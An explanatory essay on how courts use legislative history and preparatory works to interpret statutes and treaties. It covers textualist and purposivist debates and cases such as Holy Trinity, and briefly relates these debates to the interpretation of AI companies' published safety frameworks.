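# Legislative History and Preparatory Works as Aids to Interpretation, and What They Imply for Corporate AI Safety Commitments

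## What drafting records are and how courts came to use them

Legislative history is the record a legislature creates while drafting and passing a statute, including earlier versions of the bill, hearing transcripts, committee reports and debates. Lawyers call the similar records left by treaty negotiators travaux préparatoires, or preparatory works, a term many countries also use for the records behind their own statutes. Courts turn to this material when the wording of a statute or treaty is open to dispute. Judges have long disagreed about how far courts should rely on it, if at all, most openly in the United States since the 1980s. A version of this disagreement has now arisen over the safety commitments that AI companies publish.

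### Why rules need interpreting

Suppose a state legislature passes a law that says, "No public library shall lend a book to the same reader for more than thirty days." A reader returns a novel on the thirtieth day, borrows it again the same afternoon, and keeps it for another two weeks. The library has complied if the limit applies to each loan, but it has broken the law if the limit applies to the reader's total time with the book. The wording allows either reading. An official who has to decide between them will want more than the clause to go on, and one place to look is what the legislators wrote and said while they were drafting it.

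Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a survey for the US Congress, explains why legislatures often produce such clauses. Words are inexact even in everyday conversation, and a statute has to cover situations that nobody can list in advance, so drafters write in general terms, often on purpose. They may want to leave the details to the agency that will enforce the law, or they may have settled on a vague phrase as a compromise. Sometimes they simply didn't think of the case. The standard example, which the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued over in 1958, is the rule "No vehicles in the park." It is unclear whether this bans a pushchair, an ambulance, or a wartime truck that the city wants to mount on a pedestal as a memorial.

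### The papers that lawmaking leaves behind

A US federal statute normally starts as a bill introduced by a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate. The first records are the bill's text and any introductory remarks that the sponsor places in the Congressional Record, the official report of proceedings. The bill then usually goes to a committee, and often then to a subcommittee. Members may ask government departments for written views, hold hearings at which witnesses testify, and meet to amend the text in a session called a markup. This stage leaves published hearings, but often no record of the detailed argument over wording. Subcommittees debate and amend bills extensively but seldom circulate transcripts of those sessions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025), a guide for congressional staff.

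Most bills die in committee. When a committee votes to send a bill to the full chamber, it commonly explains the bill in a committee report, which the House requires and the Senate does not. The members' aides prepare the report, which typically states the bill's purpose and explains particular provisions. It may also list changes to existing law and the committee's votes on amendments.

The full chamber debates the bill next, and the debate appears in the Congressional Record. A floor statement is what a member says in the chamber or inserts in the Record without saying it aloud. The Record comes out in a daily edition and, some years later, a permanent one. The wording may differ because editors can change the text in the meantime.

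The other chamber then goes through a similar process. If it passes a different version, the two chambers can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, whose members may take up only the points in disagreement. A majority of the committee's members from each chamber must accept the result. They usually issue a conference report containing the agreed text and a joint explanatory statement, in which they may explain why they chose one chamber's provision over the other's. Once both chambers have passed identical text, the bill goes to the president, who may sign it and add a signing statement. The government's printing office publishes successive versions of the bill, so a researcher can compare them to find the stage at which a phrase was added or removed.

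Duke Law's library research guide, *Federal Legislative History*, classes all of these papers as persuasive authority, which a judge may give weight to or disregard. According to the guide, legislators' post-enactment statements about a law's meaning are not legislative history, and courts usually find them less persuasive.

The process of making treaties is less uniform. A group of governments or a body of experts prepares a draft, often after sending out questionnaires, and governments comment on it. Delegates then meet, propose amendments and debate them in committees, while a secretariat keeps minutes. The delegates adopt a text, which states sign and ratify. The drafts, questionnaires, reports and minutes together make up the travaux préparatoires. Some negotiations leave extensive records and others leave very few. Treaty law has its own rules, which rank the text above these records.

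### Two schools and three possible rules

Two notions of meaning recur throughout this subject. Drafters' intent is what the people who wrote a text meant it to require. Public meaning is what the text conveys to a reasonable reader who has only the text and its public context. The two usually coincide, but they can differ. Suppose everyone who worked on the library clause was thinking of readers who keep new novels all summer. Drafters' intent would then favour a limit on total time, even if most people unfamiliar with the debate would read the sentence as a limit on each loan.

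Purposivism holds that a court should read a law's words so as to carry out the aims for which the law was passed. Textualism holds that a court should apply the meaning the enacted words had for a reasonable reader, and give no authority to what legislators intended. Purposivists and textualists both claim to be obeying the legislature. Both also accept, as Brannon explains, that Congress's actual intent on the precise point before a court is usually unknowable, so each group uses an objective substitute. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, and textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey with its words.

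In *Arlington Central School District Board of Education v. Murphy* (2006), Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether legislative history could change the reading of one phrase. A federal statute on the education of children with disabilities let courts award parents who won a suit "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs." The parents in the case also wanted to recover what they had paid an expert. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, held that attorneys' fees do not include expert fees and that legislative history could not change unambiguous text. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, relying on the legislative history and on the statute's basic purpose of guaranteeing these children a good public education. He conceded that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but maintained that it was "legislatively the more likely."

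Few judges follow only one approach. Brannon cites a survey of forty-two federal appellate judges by Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner, who described the predominant approach as "intentional eclecticism." Even committed textualists sometimes consult the record for a limited purpose, such as checking whether a word had a technical meaning.

A legal system can choose among three basic rules for drafting records. It can let courts use them whenever a judge finds them helpful, even if the text looks clear. It can exclude them entirely. Or it can adopt conditional admission, which lets courts use them only under stated conditions, usually that the text is ambiguous or leads to absurdity. American federal courts have followed something close to each rule at different times.

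### How American courts took up the practice, and turned against it

American courts at first refused to consult drafting records, following a rule inherited from England. *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution* (Parrillo, 2013) traces the rule to a time when Parliament prohibited the publication of its debates, so judges had no lawful record to read. Parliament began to permit publication in 1771, but English judges kept the rule, and American judges followed it until after the middle of the nineteenth century.

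A complete verbatim transcript of congressional debates was available from 1850. The House made committee reports mandatory in 1880, and by about 1900 Senate committees were issuing them on most of the bills they sent to the floor. In 1892 the Supreme Court relied partly on committee reports to depart from the literal words of a statute in *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States*, which became the leading authority for consulting such material. Lawyers did not take up the practice immediately, and Parrillo's main contribution is to show how long the delay was and how abruptly it ended.

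Parrillo's research assistants counted, by hand, the citations to bills, hearings, reports and debates in Supreme Court cases on federal statutes. They covered every fifth year from 1900 to 1950 and every year from 1930 to 1945. The share of cases with at least one such citation rose from 20% in 1935 to 44% in 1940, and averaged 45% over 1940–45. The average number of citations per case rose even more steeply, from 0.9 in the 1930s to 3.5 in 1940–45. Parrillo cites an earlier study by Nicholas Zeppos as evidence that the justices had not simply begun to cite more of everything. Zeppos sampled cases from selected years and found that legislative history rose from less than 2% of all citations in 1932 to more than 10% in 1944.

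The Court's membership is part of the explanation. President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed progressive justices who doubted that words alone could settle hard cases and wanted judges to reason openly about policy. Seven of the nine heaviest users of legislative history between 1930 and 1945 were his appointees. Some judges had applied a "plain meaning rule," a form of conditional admission under which they would not look at the record if the text was clear. In May 1940, in *United States v. American Trucking Associations*, five Roosevelt appointees outvoted their four colleagues and declared that no rule of law forbids using an available aid to meaning, however clear the words may appear at first. The new appointments do not fully explain the change, however, since the older justices also began to cite far more of this material after 1940.

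Parrillo puts more weight on the growth of the federal agencies under the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic regulation and relief. Research into legislative history was slow and expensive. The documents filled thousands of volumes, poorly indexed or not indexed at all, and a lawyer needed to know how Congress worked to tell which of them mattered. An agency that worked only on one or a few statutes could assemble the history once and use it in case after case. Its officials had also often helped to draft the bills, testified at hearings, and ghostwritten committee reports and speeches for members of Congress, who had little staff of their own before the late 1940s.

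To test the idea, Parrillo compared the citations in a sample of opinions from 1940–45 with the parties' briefs. In cases where the federal government filed a brief, 33% of the citations appeared only in the government's brief and 10% only in the briefs of others. Another 22% appeared in both, and 34% appeared in no brief, which suggests that the justices and their clerks found most of those themselves. A match does not prove that a justice took the citation from the brief, but the gap between the government and everyone else is wide. Parrillo concludes that legislative history was, at least in its origin, a "statist" tool, through which the bureaucracy conveyed its views to the courts under the authority of Congress. By the late 1940s Justice Robert Jackson, who had used legislative history enthusiastically, was objecting that it left almost no one but the government and a few law firms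 able to know the law.

Courts' use of legislative history rose again in the 1970s and early 1980s, until it appeared in more than half of the Supreme Court's opinions on federal statutes. *The Paradoxical Impact of Scalia's Campaign Against Legislative History* (Benjamin and Renberg, 2020) dates the start of the reaction to 1985, when Antonin Scalia, then an appeals court judge and soon afterwards a Supreme Court justice, began to argue that judges should stop invoking legislative history. Conservative judges were more receptive than liberal ones. The U.S. Department of Justice joined the criticism with *Using and misusing legislative history* (1989), a 123-page report to the Attorney General. Patricia Wald, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, defended the use of legislative history, as did her colleague Abner Mikva, a former congressman, and Stephen Breyer, then an appeals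 court judge in New England and earlier chief counsel to a Senate committee.

The journalist Taylor, writing at the time in *Deciphering Congressional Code*, thought the political line-up was no accident. Republicans held the presidency and were filling the courts, Democrats ran Congress, and a court that ignored committee reports would shift power away from the people who wrote them. Parrillo offers a different explanation, as a hypothesis for others to test. By the 1980s, activists, business lobbyists and a much larger congressional staff were all adding statements to the record, and judges were worn out from trying to make sense of it. In this account, relying only on the text let judges keep overruling agencies without having to master the agencies' files.

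Whatever the cause, the Supreme Court's citations to legislative history fell steeply. Parrillo calculates that a case on a federal statute contained on average 7.8 of them in 1980–86, 4.4 in 1987–92 and 2.6 in 1993–98. Justice Elena Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now," but in a 2022 dissent she took it back and accused her colleagues of being textualist only when it suited them. The Court still uses legislative history, and Brannon notes that majorities increasingly decide a case on the text and then mention the history as further support for "those who consider" it.

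### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards it will apply when they appear. It typically covers a few areas of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and ties safeguards to a level of capability in each. The company writes the text without legislative debate, interprets it, applies it to its own models and can revise it. Its drafters have to write general language for models that do not yet exist, so they cannot foresee every case. For some time, vague clauses in these frameworks mattered mainly to specialists. Now models are reaching the capability levels the frameworks describe, outsiders check each release against the published wording, and some law has begun to apply to them, including California's SB 53, which requires large developers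 to publish a framework. When a clause has two fair readings, the people who drafted it may explain what they meant, and readers have to decide how much weight to give that explanation. In 2026, a dispute of this kind arose over a clause in OpenAI's framework, which it calls the Preparedness Framework.

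## How a court gets from a committee report to a meaning

Members of Congress vote on a bill's text, not on the committee report, so a judge who relies on the report needs an argument that links it to the text. To make that argument, the judge finds an unclear passage in the text, finds a record that bears on it, asks how close the record's author was to the decision, and infers what the legislature as a whole accepted.

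### The four steps

The text alone decides many cases. In *Statutes*, a lecture on his work as a federal appeals judge, Katzmann (2012) describes a man who bought 24.48 grams of the decongestant pseudoephedrine from six pharmacies within thirty days, when the legal limit was nine grams. Other clauses were harder to interpret. Congress made it unlawful for a person "convicted in any court" of a serious crime to possess a gun. A defendant argued that foreign courts did not count, and Katzmann's court agreed. Congress also barred claims against the government for "negligent transmission" of mail, but the court allowed a suit by a customer who had tripped over letters that the carrier left on her porch. The Supreme Court later took the same view on both points. The dispute in *Arlington* over experts' fees also came through Katzmann's court, where the parents had won.

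Once there is a doubt, the judge needs a record that addresses that doubt, not just the same subject. Suppose the committee behind the library clause, with its thirty-day limit, reported that it wanted to stop a few readers from monopolising popular books. That helps a little, but a limit on each loan would also serve the aim, if less well. A sentence saying that a reader may borrow a book again after returning it would be far more useful. Such sentences are hard to find because drafters who failed to foresee a case had no reason to write about it.

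The judge then has to consider who was speaking. A librarian who testified at a hearing knew about libraries but had no say in the wording. The committee's members did, but most of the legislators who passed the clause were not on the committee. The last step is therefore to assume that the other legislators knew of the committee's explanation and agreed with it, or that they were content to leave such details to the committee. This step is the hardest to prove, and the ranking of sources is largely an attempt to establish when a judge can safely take it.

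### Which records carry more weight

Courts tend to rank a record higher the better its author knew the text and the more likely other members were to have the explanation before they voted. Conference reports do well on both counts because members of both chambers produce them at the last stage, when the wording is final. But their explanations may not help with a clause the chambers never disputed.

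Reports from the committees of each chamber rank next, or share the top place. In *Zuber v. Allen* (1969), which Brannon cites, the Supreme Court described a committee report as the "considered and collective understanding" of the members who drafted and studied the bill. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave another reason to rely on these reports in 2018, saying that they circulate with the bill and that members and their aides treat them as a reliable guide to its meaning.

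Statements by a bill's sponsors and floor managers, the members who steer it through debate, carry less weight than committee reports. Sponsors and managers know the bill well, so colleagues put questions to them. In *North Haven Board of Education v. Bell* (1982), the Supreme Court called a sponsor's remarks "an authoritative guide" to the language he had written, though it added that one legislator's statements might not be controlling. But a sponsor also wants votes, and may tell one colleague that a clause is sweeping and another that it is modest.

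Other floor statements rank lower because, as the Court put it in *Zuber*, they "reflect at best the understanding of individual Congressmen." Justice Robert Jackson, by 1951 a critic of the whole practice, would not go beyond committee reports because he thought remarks in debate were often neither candid nor accurate. Hearings usually rank lower still. Most witnesses are outsiders, many with an interest in the result, and they often discuss a draft that the committee later changes. Their testimony is better evidence of the problem Congress was looking at than of the solution it chose. Statements that legislators make after the law has passed rank lowest.

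Judges treat this order as a rule of thumb. The *Zuber* Court allowed that "extensive and thoughtful debate" might outweigh a report. The order also assumes that the authors wrote to inform their colleagues, not to influence a future judge.

### What a record can show

A source's rank is only part of what matters, because the same report can support a strong inference or a weak one. Statements of purpose are the easiest to find and the least precise. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court considered whether a ban on racial discrimination in employment prevented a company from running a training scheme to bring in more black workers. Justice William Brennan accepted that a literal reading arguably did prevent it. He relied on the committee report and senators' speeches to show that Congress had wanted to end the exclusion of black workers, and concluded that it had left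 employers free to pursue the same aim voluntarily. The history was good evidence of Congress's aim but weaker evidence of how far Congress had gone in pursuing it, since legislators often pursue an aim only up to a point.

A definition is more useful because a judge can try substituting the committee's explanation of a phrase for the phrase itself. The Supreme Court did this in *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988), where it used a committee report to work out when the government's position in a lawsuit was "substantially justified." An example is precise only about the case it describes. If a legislator tells the chamber that a bill covers office clerks, a judge with a case about schoolteachers still has to work out the principle behind the example.

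If legislators considered a provision and dropped it from a bill, a court may also infer that they did not want it. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court treated Congress's rejection of proposals while drafting an immigration law as a sign of deliberate choice. But legislators vote against an amendment for different reasons. Some dislike the idea, some think the bill already covers the point, and some just want the session to end. Often only one committee or chamber considered the proposal. Courts place more trust in a comparison between an old statute and its amended version, because Congress enacted both. Brannon explains that courts presume Congress meant the change to have a real effect.

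A legislature's silence supports the weakest inference. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), Brennan pointed out that Congress had not tried to overturn *Weber* in the eight years since that decision, and took this as a sign that the Court had read the statute correctly. Justice Antonin Scalia answered that legislators might have approved of the decision, but they might also have been unable to agree on a change, unaware of the matter, indifferent, or afraid to act.

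### The rector and the contract labour law

Several of these inferences appear together in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892). In September 1887 the New York City church hired E. Walpole Warren, who was living in England, as its rector. Two years earlier Congress had made it unlawful to help a foreigner migrate to the United States under a contract "to perform labor or service of any kind." The government sued the church for the penalty and won in the lower court.

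Justice David Brewer, writing for a unanimous Court, conceded that the contract was within the letter of the law, since a rector serves his church for a salary. Congress had added "of any kind," apparently to head off narrow readings. It had also exempted professional actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, which suggested that the ban covered everyone else. The text therefore left very little doubt. Brewer's doubt came from the result of applying it, because he could not believe that Congress had meant to punish a church for hiring a minister.

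He then collected evidence that Congress had been thinking only of manual work. The title of the Act mentioned "labor" but not "service." The petitions and testimony before the committees concerned unskilled workers whom employers were bringing over under contract at low wages, and none of it suggested that the country had too many clergymen. Brewer's most specific evidence was a report in which the Senate Committee on Education and Labor said it would have preferred "manual labor" or "manual service" to the bill's wording. The committee had left the text alone because it wanted the bill to pass before the session ended, and because it believed that the existing wording "will be construed" to cover only manual work.

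Brewer added a long survey of charters, constitutions and customs, meant to show that no American legislature would have acted against religion. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment against the church, holding that Warren's contract was within the letter of the statute but outside the intention of the legislature, and that it "therefore cannot be within the statute."

The Senate report is unusually good evidence because the committee discussed the very phrase in dispute, but it also poses a problem for Brewer. The committee wanted different words because it saw that a critic might read the existing ones more broadly. Instead of changing them, it predicted how others would read them. A senator who preferred the broader law could have read the report, seen that the text was unchanged, and happily voted for it.

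### Did the Court misread the history?

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in 1998 that the Court had misread the record, because the relevant history continued after the committee's report. Blatt (2009) summarizes his findings in *Missing the Mark*. The bill moved slowly after the report, and the senator managing it offered several amendments in the hope of getting a vote before the adjournment. One of them would have exempted intellectual work. The Senate adjourned without acting on the bill. When the bill came back in the next session, it carried other amendments but no such exemption, although there was plenty of time to add one. In debate, the manager apparently accepted that the bill covered intellectual work.

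Blatt adds that skilled craftsmen, including glassworkers, had lobbied for the law before the unskilled joined them, and that a member of the House Labor Committee had said it would apply to a clerk. He regards the Senate committee's excuse about time as posturing because the Senate can adopt an uncontroversial amendment by a quick voice vote. That seems too strong, since both chambers must pass identical text and, as Blatt himself notes, one new exception might have led other senators to demand theirs. The manager's answer in debate is also less clear than the summary suggests. A critic had complained that the bill reached skilled labourers, and the manager, who was not discussing clergymen, replied that it would apply to those labourers if they were liable to be imported under such contracts.

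Chomsky (2000), in *Unlocking the Mysteries of Holy Trinity*, replied that a complete history of the statute and the case supports both the Court's judgment and the use of legislative history. According to Blatt, her research showed that ministers were not part of the "contract labor system" that troubled Congress, though she also disagreed with Brewer's reading of the legislative history. Vermeule's evidence and Chomsky's conclusion are easier to reconcile than the tone of the quarrel suggests. The later history of the bill is strong evidence against the general exemption for intellectual work that Brewer claimed to have found. It is much weaker evidence on whether anyone in Congress thought of hiring a rector as the practice they were trying to stop. But Chomsky's narrower argument depends on Congress's purpose, and legislators sometimes knowingly pass a rule that is wider than the problem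 they set out to solve.

The legal scholar Krishnakumar describes *Holy Trinity* as Vermeule's cautionary example of how badly judges can decipher a legislative record. As Siegel summarizes it in *Judicial Interpretation in the Cost-Benefit Crucible*, Vermeule's later, economic argument is that courts should stop going beyond the plain text because we know that doing so is expensive and don't know whether it helps. One famous mistake cannot show how often judges make such mistakes, but this one shows how a judge can go wrong with an authentic document from a respectable committee by not reading far enough in the record.

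### The case for trusting committees

Even a judge who reads the whole record correctly still has to justify treating a committee's understanding as the whole chamber's. The best argument for doing so is that members of Congress depend on its committees. Several hundred people have to vote on tax, medicine, shipping and much else, and no one can master all of it, so they divide the work among committees whose members often stay for years and come to know their subjects. Katzmann contends that Congress intends its laws to be understood through these processes and the reliable records they produce. On this view, a court that refuses to look at the reports ignores how Congress makes its decisions. Stephen Breyer, a former Senate committee counsel, made much the same case in a 1992 article and urged judges to respect Congress's own procedures.

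Political scientists have tested part of this argument. In 1975 Donald Matthews and James Stimson published a study of what they called cue-taking, in which a member who knows little about a bill follows a trusted colleague who knows more. They interviewed a random sample of 100 House members, who named committee leaders among the colleagues they relied on. They then wrote a computer program that predicted each member's votes from the positions of likely cue-givers. It correctly predicted roughly 88% of about 400,000 individual votes from 1965 to 1969.

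That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because members of the same party often vote alike without following one another. In 2019, Christian Fong avoided this problem by studying members who joined a committee mid-session, after a death, resignation or transfer had opened a seat. Cosponsorship between these members and their existing circle of colleagues rose significantly after they joined. The colleagues and their politics had not changed, so the likelier explanation is that they trusted the new committee member's knowledge.

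It seems safe to conclude that members defer to specialists, but it is less certain what they defer about. A cue tells a member whether to support a bill, whereas a court wants to know what one phrase in it means. A senator might have followed the committee's lead on contract labour without wondering whether the ban included preaching. A judge who relies on the voting studies to justify the authority of reports has to assume that members who leave the substance of a bill to a committee also leave it to explain the details. That is a reasonable description of how people delegate work, and it doesn't require anyone to have read the report. Textualists object that the Constitution gives committees no power to delegate or receive lawmaking authority in this way, but this objection doesn't address whether members in fact rely on them.

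### Statements made after the vote

Reliance also explains why post-enactment statements rank lowest. Members can rely on a statement only if it is available before they vote. As Scalia wrote for the Court in 2011, post-enactment material "could have had no effect on the congressional vote." The people making these statements may also have changed their minds or learned which reading would help them in a current dispute. They may not have belonged to the Congress that passed the law.

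Later legislation is different, because Congress has enacted it. In March 1891, before the Supreme Court heard *Holy Trinity*, Congress exempted "ministers of any religious denomination" from the contract labour law. The lower court's ruling against the church had prompted the change, but Brewer never mentioned it. Blatt considers the exemption better evidence for the church than anything in Brewer's opinion, and four years after *Holy Trinity* the Supreme Court used the 1891 exceptions as evidence of what the original Act meant. But the exemption could also suggest that the original Act did cover ministers, because people do not usually add an exception for something a rule never covered. If Congress had thought the Act applied only to manual work, it could simply have said so.

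Bills that fail are much weaker evidence. In *Flood v. Kuhn* (1972), the Supreme Court kept professional baseball's old exemption from antitrust law, although it now thought the reasoning behind it was wrong. Members of Congress had introduced more than fifty bills on the subject since 1953, and those that passed one chamber would all have extended the exemption to other sports. The majority inferred that Congress was content with baseball's exemption. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, inferred from the failure of the same bills that Congress disliked such exemptions.

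By the time of Scalia's 2011 opinion, most courts gave post-enactment legislative history little or no weight. Baum's *The Major Questions Doctrine and Post-Enactment Legislative History* (2026) found that the Supreme Court had nevertheless returned to it in cases under the major questions doctrine, which requires a federal agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it exercises a power of great economic or political importance. Baum traces the practice to a forerunner of the doctrine, a 2000 case in which the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco as a drug. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor relied on six later statutes about tobacco, and on Congress's rejection of bills that would have given the agency this power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on power-station emissions, the Court again cited schemes that Congress had declined to enact. In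 *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it cited more than eighty bills on student loans when it struck down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt.

Justice Neil Gorsuch has defended using failed bills, arguing that they only help show whether a question is "major" and do not affect what the statute means. Baum answers that whether a question is major now largely decides what the statute means. In the student debt case, the majority spent several pages on whether the question was major, then one paragraph on whether the statute clearly authorised the plan. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats the later evidence as part of a statute's context, but Baum thinks this is open to the same objections Scalia raised against the older cases. Baum relies on a close reading of leading opinions rather than a count, so the evidence cannot show how often failed bills changed a result. It does show that judges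 who reject this material elsewhere use it in major questions cases, and only against the agency. In the older cases, it usually helped preserve an existing interpretation.

Baum also expects legislators to notice how courts use their remarks and failed bills. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, said that the president could not cancel student debt without Congress. She later supported his plan, and the Court quoted her earlier remark when it struck the plan down. Legislators who see this have a reason to keep their doubts about a president's powers to themselves, and to hesitate to introduce a bill whose failure a court might later use against them.

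## Why textualists refuse drafting records even when they are accurate

A more careful judge could have avoided Brewer's mistake in *Holy Trinity* by reading the rest of the Senate's record. But textualists also have objections that apply even when the record is complete and honest. Three justices relied on one in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), where all the justices agreed on the result and differed only about whether to mention a committee report.

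The Dodd–Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation and defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Paul Somers had reported his suspicions only inside his company, which then fired him. All nine justices held that the definition excluded him. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for six of them, added that this result fit the law's purpose, which she took mainly from a Senate committee report. Clarence Thomas, joined by Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, declined to join that part of the opinion. Even if a majority of Congress had read the report, agreed with it and voted with the same intent, he wrote, Americans are "governed by what Congress enacted rather than by what it intended." The law firm Akin Gump found his objection striking because Ginsburg had cited no other legislative history, and committee reports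 are the kind that courts trust most.

### Only the text became law

The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass a bill's text and present it to the president, but committee reports do not go through this procedure. A senator who dislikes a clause in a bill can propose an amendment, but cannot amend a sentence in the report of a committee they do not sit on. Scalia thought this a worse problem than unreliability. Balls & Strikes, a legal commentary site, quotes his 1993 remark that "the greatest defect of legislative history is its illegitimacy."

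*In re Sinclair* (1989) required Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, to choose between a statute and a clear statement of what its drafters wanted. Congress had created a new form of bankruptcy for family farmers and provided that it would not apply to cases already under way, but the conference committee wrote that judges could let farmers with pending cases switch to it where that was fair. Easterbrook followed the statute. He reasoned that a poll revealing what members of Congress wanted would not create legal rules, because wishes become rules only after they go through the constitutional procedure for enacting laws.

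Defenders of legislative history can accept all of this. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, now its main advocate on the Supreme Court, agrees that it is not law and should not override unambiguous text. Defenders usually argue that a report is evidence of what the law means, and that judges rely on plenty of other evidence that Congress never enacted. In a 1992 article, Stephen Breyer listed context, tradition, custom, precedent and dictionaries, and asked why judges should give up legislative history when they kept the rest.

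Textualists can defend consulting dictionaries while excluding committee reports. A dictionary records how people generally use a word, so it helps show what a reader would have understood, while a committee report records what a small group wanted. But this defense assumes that judges should look for public meaning. A judge looking for Congress's aims will find the report more useful. The enactment procedure settles which words are law, and *Sinclair* shows why that matters. But the procedure does not settle how to choose between two readings that the words allow, so a textualist who wants to exclude reports at that point needs another argument.

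### Letting committees fill in the law

One reason, given in *Textualism as a Nondelegation Doctrine* (Manning, 1997), is that Congress may not delegate lawmaking to its own members. This objection applies even if Congress passes a vague bill knowing that judges treat committee reports as authoritative and expecting them to find the details there, so that it could be said to have adopted the committee's explanation. Congress may leave details to an agency or a court, which it does not control, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly stopped it from keeping such power for a part of itself. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), for example, the Court struck down a law that let a single chamber overturn an official's decision not to deport someone. If judges defer to a committee's explanation, the committee can settle a point on which neither chamber has voted and which the president has had no chance to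 veto, and Congress has less reason to write clearly.

Scalia had raised a similar worry in 1985. Courts routinely deferred to the detail in committee reports, so committees added more. This, he wrote, was "converting a system of judicial construction into a system of committee-staff prescription."

The delegation argument can be applied to a real case, the Supreme Court's *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd* (2026). Saba buys large stakes in poorly performing investment funds and presses them to change. Several funds adopted resolutions limiting the votes of large shareholders, and Saba sued under the Investment Company Act to undo the resolutions. The section it relied on limits when courts may deny "rescission," the undoing of a contract, but does not expressly let anyone sue. When Congress rewrote that section in 1980, the House committee noted in its report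 that the Supreme Court had become reluctant to find unstated rights to sue, and wrote that the committee "expects the courts to imply private rights of action under this legislation."

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, asked why a committee that wanted private lawsuits and knew the Court was reluctant to allow them had not put them in the bill. Perhaps its members doubted that the House, the Senate and the president would agree, or feared upsetting a compromise. She wrote that there was no way to know, and that the views of a 42-member House committee and a 15-member Senate committee "are not the law."

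Jackson, dissenting, replied that the committees only wanted courts to go on allowing suits for rescission. In 1979 the Court had found a right to bring such suits in a companion statute with identical wording. She compared committee reports to the manual a manufacturer writes for assembling its product. She added that the reports usually circulate at least two days before the floor debate, and that a member who objects to the explanation can speak against it, offer an amendment or vote no.

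Her first point is the stronger one, though much of its support comes from the 1979 decision rather than the reports. The second shows only that members could have known what the committees expected, not that they agreed to it. Manning's argument seems most persuasive where a committee asks courts for something that the bill does not contain. It is weaker where a committee explains a phrase in the bill, since the chambers did vote on that phrase. Barrett made a similar distinction when she complained that Jackson had not checked how the disputed words were used in the reports.

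### What a reader can be expected to know

A law also binds people who had no part in making it, and they need to be able to find out what it requires. In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), Scalia argued that it was incompatible with fair government to let a law's meaning depend on what the lawgiver meant rather than on what the lawgiver promulgated. He thought this was worse than the emperor Nero's reported practice of posting edicts high up on pillars, where people could not easily read them. Barrett relied on the same book in the Saba case, writing that a judge's task is "to read words, not minds" because courts look for the intent that a reasonable person would gather from the text.

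Part of this objection is the cost of the research, which Robert Jackson had complained about in the 1940s. Scalia, who had headed the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, estimated that his staff there spent 60 percent of their time finding and reading legislative history. Online collections have since made searching much cheaper, but someone still has to read the results.

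One reply is that hardly any citizens read statutes either. They ask lawyers, who already consult court decisions, definitions in other statutes and sometimes old dictionaries, and who can read a committee report too. This answers the complaint about access better than the complaint about fairness. A person who reads a clear prohibition, obeys it, and then loses a case because of a sentence in a committee report has good reason to feel cheated. The fairness complaint is weaker when the report narrows the law, as in *Holy Trinity*, where the church escaped a penalty because of the Senate report.

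Legislators also need notice of how judges will read their work. Reason's *Justice Barrett v. Justice Jackson On Textualism*, a commentary broadly sympathetic to textualism, raises a difficulty about older statutes. Members of Congress in the late 1970s could reasonably expect judges to read their reports, because judges then did so routinely. The 1980 committees wrote for those judges, but a Court with different habits read their work more than four decades later. Barrett's question about why they had not changed the bill has some force, since they knew the Court was growing stricter, but that Court still consulted committee reports when it looked for unstated rights to sue.

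The arguments about enactment and delegation rest on the US Constitution and have little bearing on a text that no legislature passed. The argument about notice applies wherever one group writes a text that other people have to rely on, such as a statute, a treaty or a company's published policy.

### Earlier statutes and ratification debates

Textualists refuse committee reports on principle, but they still read a good deal of history. They distinguish legislative history, meaning what members and committees said about a bill, from statutory history, meaning how the wording changed from one version to the next. Scalia defended the use of statutory history by arguing that earlier statutes, unlike reports, "can properly be presumed to have been before all members" when they voted. Gorsuch has stressed that Congress enacted the changes in wording.

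*Nichols v. United States* (2016) is a typical use of an earlier statute's wording. A registered sex offender had moved from Kansas to the Philippines without telling Kansas. An older federal law had expressly required offenders to notify the state they were leaving, but Congress dropped those words when it replaced the law. Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, treated the change as support for concluding that the new law imposed no such duty.

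Krishnakumar's *Statutory History* (2022) studied 574 statutory cases from the first thirteen and a half terms of the Supreme Court under Chief Justice John Roberts. The justices used statutory history in 15.7% of them, and the most committed textualists used it more often than they used legislative history. Nearly two-thirds of the inferences the justices drew from statutory history conflicted with limits that textualists had set. One reason is that the justices drew conclusions not only from amendments to existing statutes, which had passed both chambers, but also from earlier drafts of bills, which had not. The two-thirds figure covers the whole Court, so it does not measure how often textualists break their own rule, but Krishnakumar finds that Scalia and Gorsuch were among those who relied on unenacted versions.

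Even when Congress enacts a change, a judge still has to guess why. In the Saba case, Jackson accused the majority of ignoring both kinds of history. Barrett admitted ignoring legislative history but said she had considered statutory history. Before 1980, the section had declared that contracts violating the Act "shall be void." Congress replaced those words with the passage about rescission. Comparing the same two enacted texts, Barrett inferred that Congress had removed the basis for a private right to sue, while Jackson inferred that it had made the right more explicit, because the Court had used the word "rescission" in 1979 to explain what "void" implied. Congress did not vote on either explanation, but the committees' own account was at least some evidence of why it made the change. Krishnakumar would have textualists check such inferences against this kind of evidence, if they draw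 them at all.

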